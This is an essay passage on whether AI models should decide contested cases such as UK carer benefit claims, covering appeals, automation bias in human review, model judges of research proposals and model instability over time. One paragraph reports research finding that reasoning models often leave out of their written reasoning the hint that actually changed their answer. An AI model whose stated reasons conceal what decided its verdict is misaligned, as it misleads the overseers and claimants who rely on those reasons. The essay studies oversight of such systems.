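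Under UK benefits law, a carer who is refused can already ask the department to reconsider, then appeal to an independent tribunal that looks at the whole case again and can hear her describe her nights. Only the next appeal is limited to errors of law. This full review is more suitable than deference, because a tribunal that accepted any verdict within a reasonable range would let the model's verdict stand in exactly the cases where it is most open to dispute.

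An appeal helps only people who bring one. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, a tenth of those claimants appeal, and the tribunal corrects 90% of the mistakes it sees. That leaves 910 people without money they should have received. Nobody is likely to appeal a wrong grant, so a carer may learn of the mistake only when the department demands repayment. The office would therefore need to look for fragile verdicts itself before it sends decision letters.

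### Whether a model's reasons explain its verdict

Judges give reasons so that the losing side knows why it lost and a higher court can find mistakes. A model can also give reasons, but good reasons are weak evidence that its verdict is stable. When three models disagreed on the outcome of the same appeals, a legal expert found no unsound analysis on either side. A reviewer who saw only one of those answers might well have approved it.

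The reasons a model gives may also leave out the factor that decided its verdict. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Those models are old, and newer ones may disclose more. But when a model gives its verdict first, as in the standard test on moral dilemmas, the explanation it writes afterwards can't have produced that verdict.

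People also reach conclusions first and find reasons later, but a judge can face questions about those reasons and has to reconcile them with earlier rulings. A model that starts each case afresh has no record of earlier rulings unless the office supplies it.

An office can test the reasons a model gives. Suppose the model refuses a claim and gives the reason that two short interruptions a night don't count as care. The office can run the claim again with an instruction that they do count and that they bring the carer's total above 35 hours. If the model still refuses, the verdict didn't depend on the reason it gave. If it grants the claim, the reason probably mattered, although an irrelevant change might also flip the verdict.

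### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Human review adds little if the reviewer defers to the model. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions, but reviewers who are right less than half the time when the system is wrong are a poor safeguard.

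This tendency to defer is called automation bias. The AI Act requires that overseers can remain aware of it, but awareness may not be enough. The abstract of *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), criticises the Act for not adequately addressing the bias's causes in a system's design and the setting where it is used. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, summarises an argument by the legal scholar Ben Green that policies requiring human oversight lack empirical support. The post also cites research suggesting that people may defer more as a system gets more accurate, so an official who has agreed with 50 correct verdicts in a row may check the next one less carefully.

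Broader evidence is less discouraging about some kinds of review. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than both. So review is most promising for cases where officials know something the model doesn't, and the office has to find out which cases those are.

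Showing people a model's uncertainty seems to help them decide when to trust it, but doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. When people saw the model's confidence, they relied on it more where it was confident and less where it wasn't. Their accuracy didn't improve, probably because they had little to add in cases where the model was uncertain. An official who can phone the carer is better placed, because they can get information the model didn't have.

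It also matters when the official sees the verdict. In the earlier example, the model gets 62% of the 200 fragile claims right, so it makes 76 mistakes. Suppose an official working alone would get 80% right and make 40. If the official sees the verdict first and accepts it without further thought half the time, the expected number of mistakes is 58, and half the benefit of review is lost. The office could avoid this by having the official decide before seeing the model's verdict, then look again at any disagreement. It could also add verdicts known to be wrong to the queue and count how many the official corrects.

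### When models judge research

AI developers increasingly use models to judge other models' work, and there may be no affected person to appeal the verdict. Occasional wrong verdicts on a chatbot's answers may average out, but if a model rejects a promising research proposal, the idea may be dropped without anyone learning whether it would have worked.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of ideas for AI safety research. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. By that estimate, people would have disagreed with the label almost a quarter of the time, which suggests that many pairs were contested.

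In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score slightly above or below half could easily be luck, and a model that guessed on every pair would have about a 4% chance of scoring 60% or more. The labels record expert opinion from before anyone has done the research, so they don't show which proposal would have turned out better. Still, the test gives no sign that newer models are better at choosing between proposals, even though they are much stronger on tasks with checkable answers.

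A lab that uses models to screen proposals could send a random sample of the rejected ones to researchers without telling them what the model decided. This would catch more mistakes than reviewing only close calls, because a model can be confidently and repeatedly wrong about what makes research worthwhile. The lab would need to fund some rejected proposals to find out whether the researchers were right.

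### Whether models should decide contested cases

Kevin Newsom, the US judge who asked chatbots about "landscaping", said at the Harvard event that judges shouldn't ask a model for the final answer in a case, though he admitted this was partly an "ick factor". Suttle's concern about fairness is a stronger reason to keep models out of contested decisions. If skilled arguments sway a model too easily, people who can afford the best advocate, or the best AI, gain an advantage that has little to do with the merits of their case. Suttle and Lillis want anyone evaluating a legal decision tool to measure and disclose how persuadable it is, but they don't call for a ban.

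Models also change over time. Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the ordinary meaning of legal words to 16 models, in more than 800,000 queries. The answers varied over time, and irrelevant remarks, such as praise for the colour red, could change them. An office that replaced its model in June might treat two carers with the same nights differently because one applied in May and the other applied after the change. The office could keep using the same version of the model, but it would also keep that version's mistakes.

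Accountability also matters, though it is harder to test. A contested decision often means choosing whose interests should give way, and people can reasonably want someone they can question and hold responsible to make that choice, even if models became more consistent.

Delay also harms people. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), one of England's most senior judges argued that AI will deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost. A carer who waits a year for a careful decision goes without the money for that year. Officials and judges are inconsistent too, so a model should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, including on their bad days and when they have too many files.

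A model is also much easier to test than a person. An office can have a model judge 50 versions of the same claim with no memory of the earlier ones, which no official could do. The office can then publish the results and repeat the tests after every update. Refusing to use a model could leave people with a less consistent system if the model flipped less often than officials on the same files and was at least as accurate on the clear ones, and if every claimant could still get a fresh human decision.

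A fair comparison would also have to include the results of appeals, because a model whose refusals people rarely challenge may look more successful than one whose mistakes a tribunal corrects. If the model and the officials were each divided over the carer's nights, the comparison couldn't show which side was right.

Here an appeal can correct the verdict and also settle the question for later claimants. For example, a higher tribunal might rule on whether short interruptions at night count as care. The tribunal has to make that ruling, but the office can then add it to the model's instructions. The model can quickly find old claims that depended on the same point, and the office can rerun them and check that the verdicts follow the ruling.
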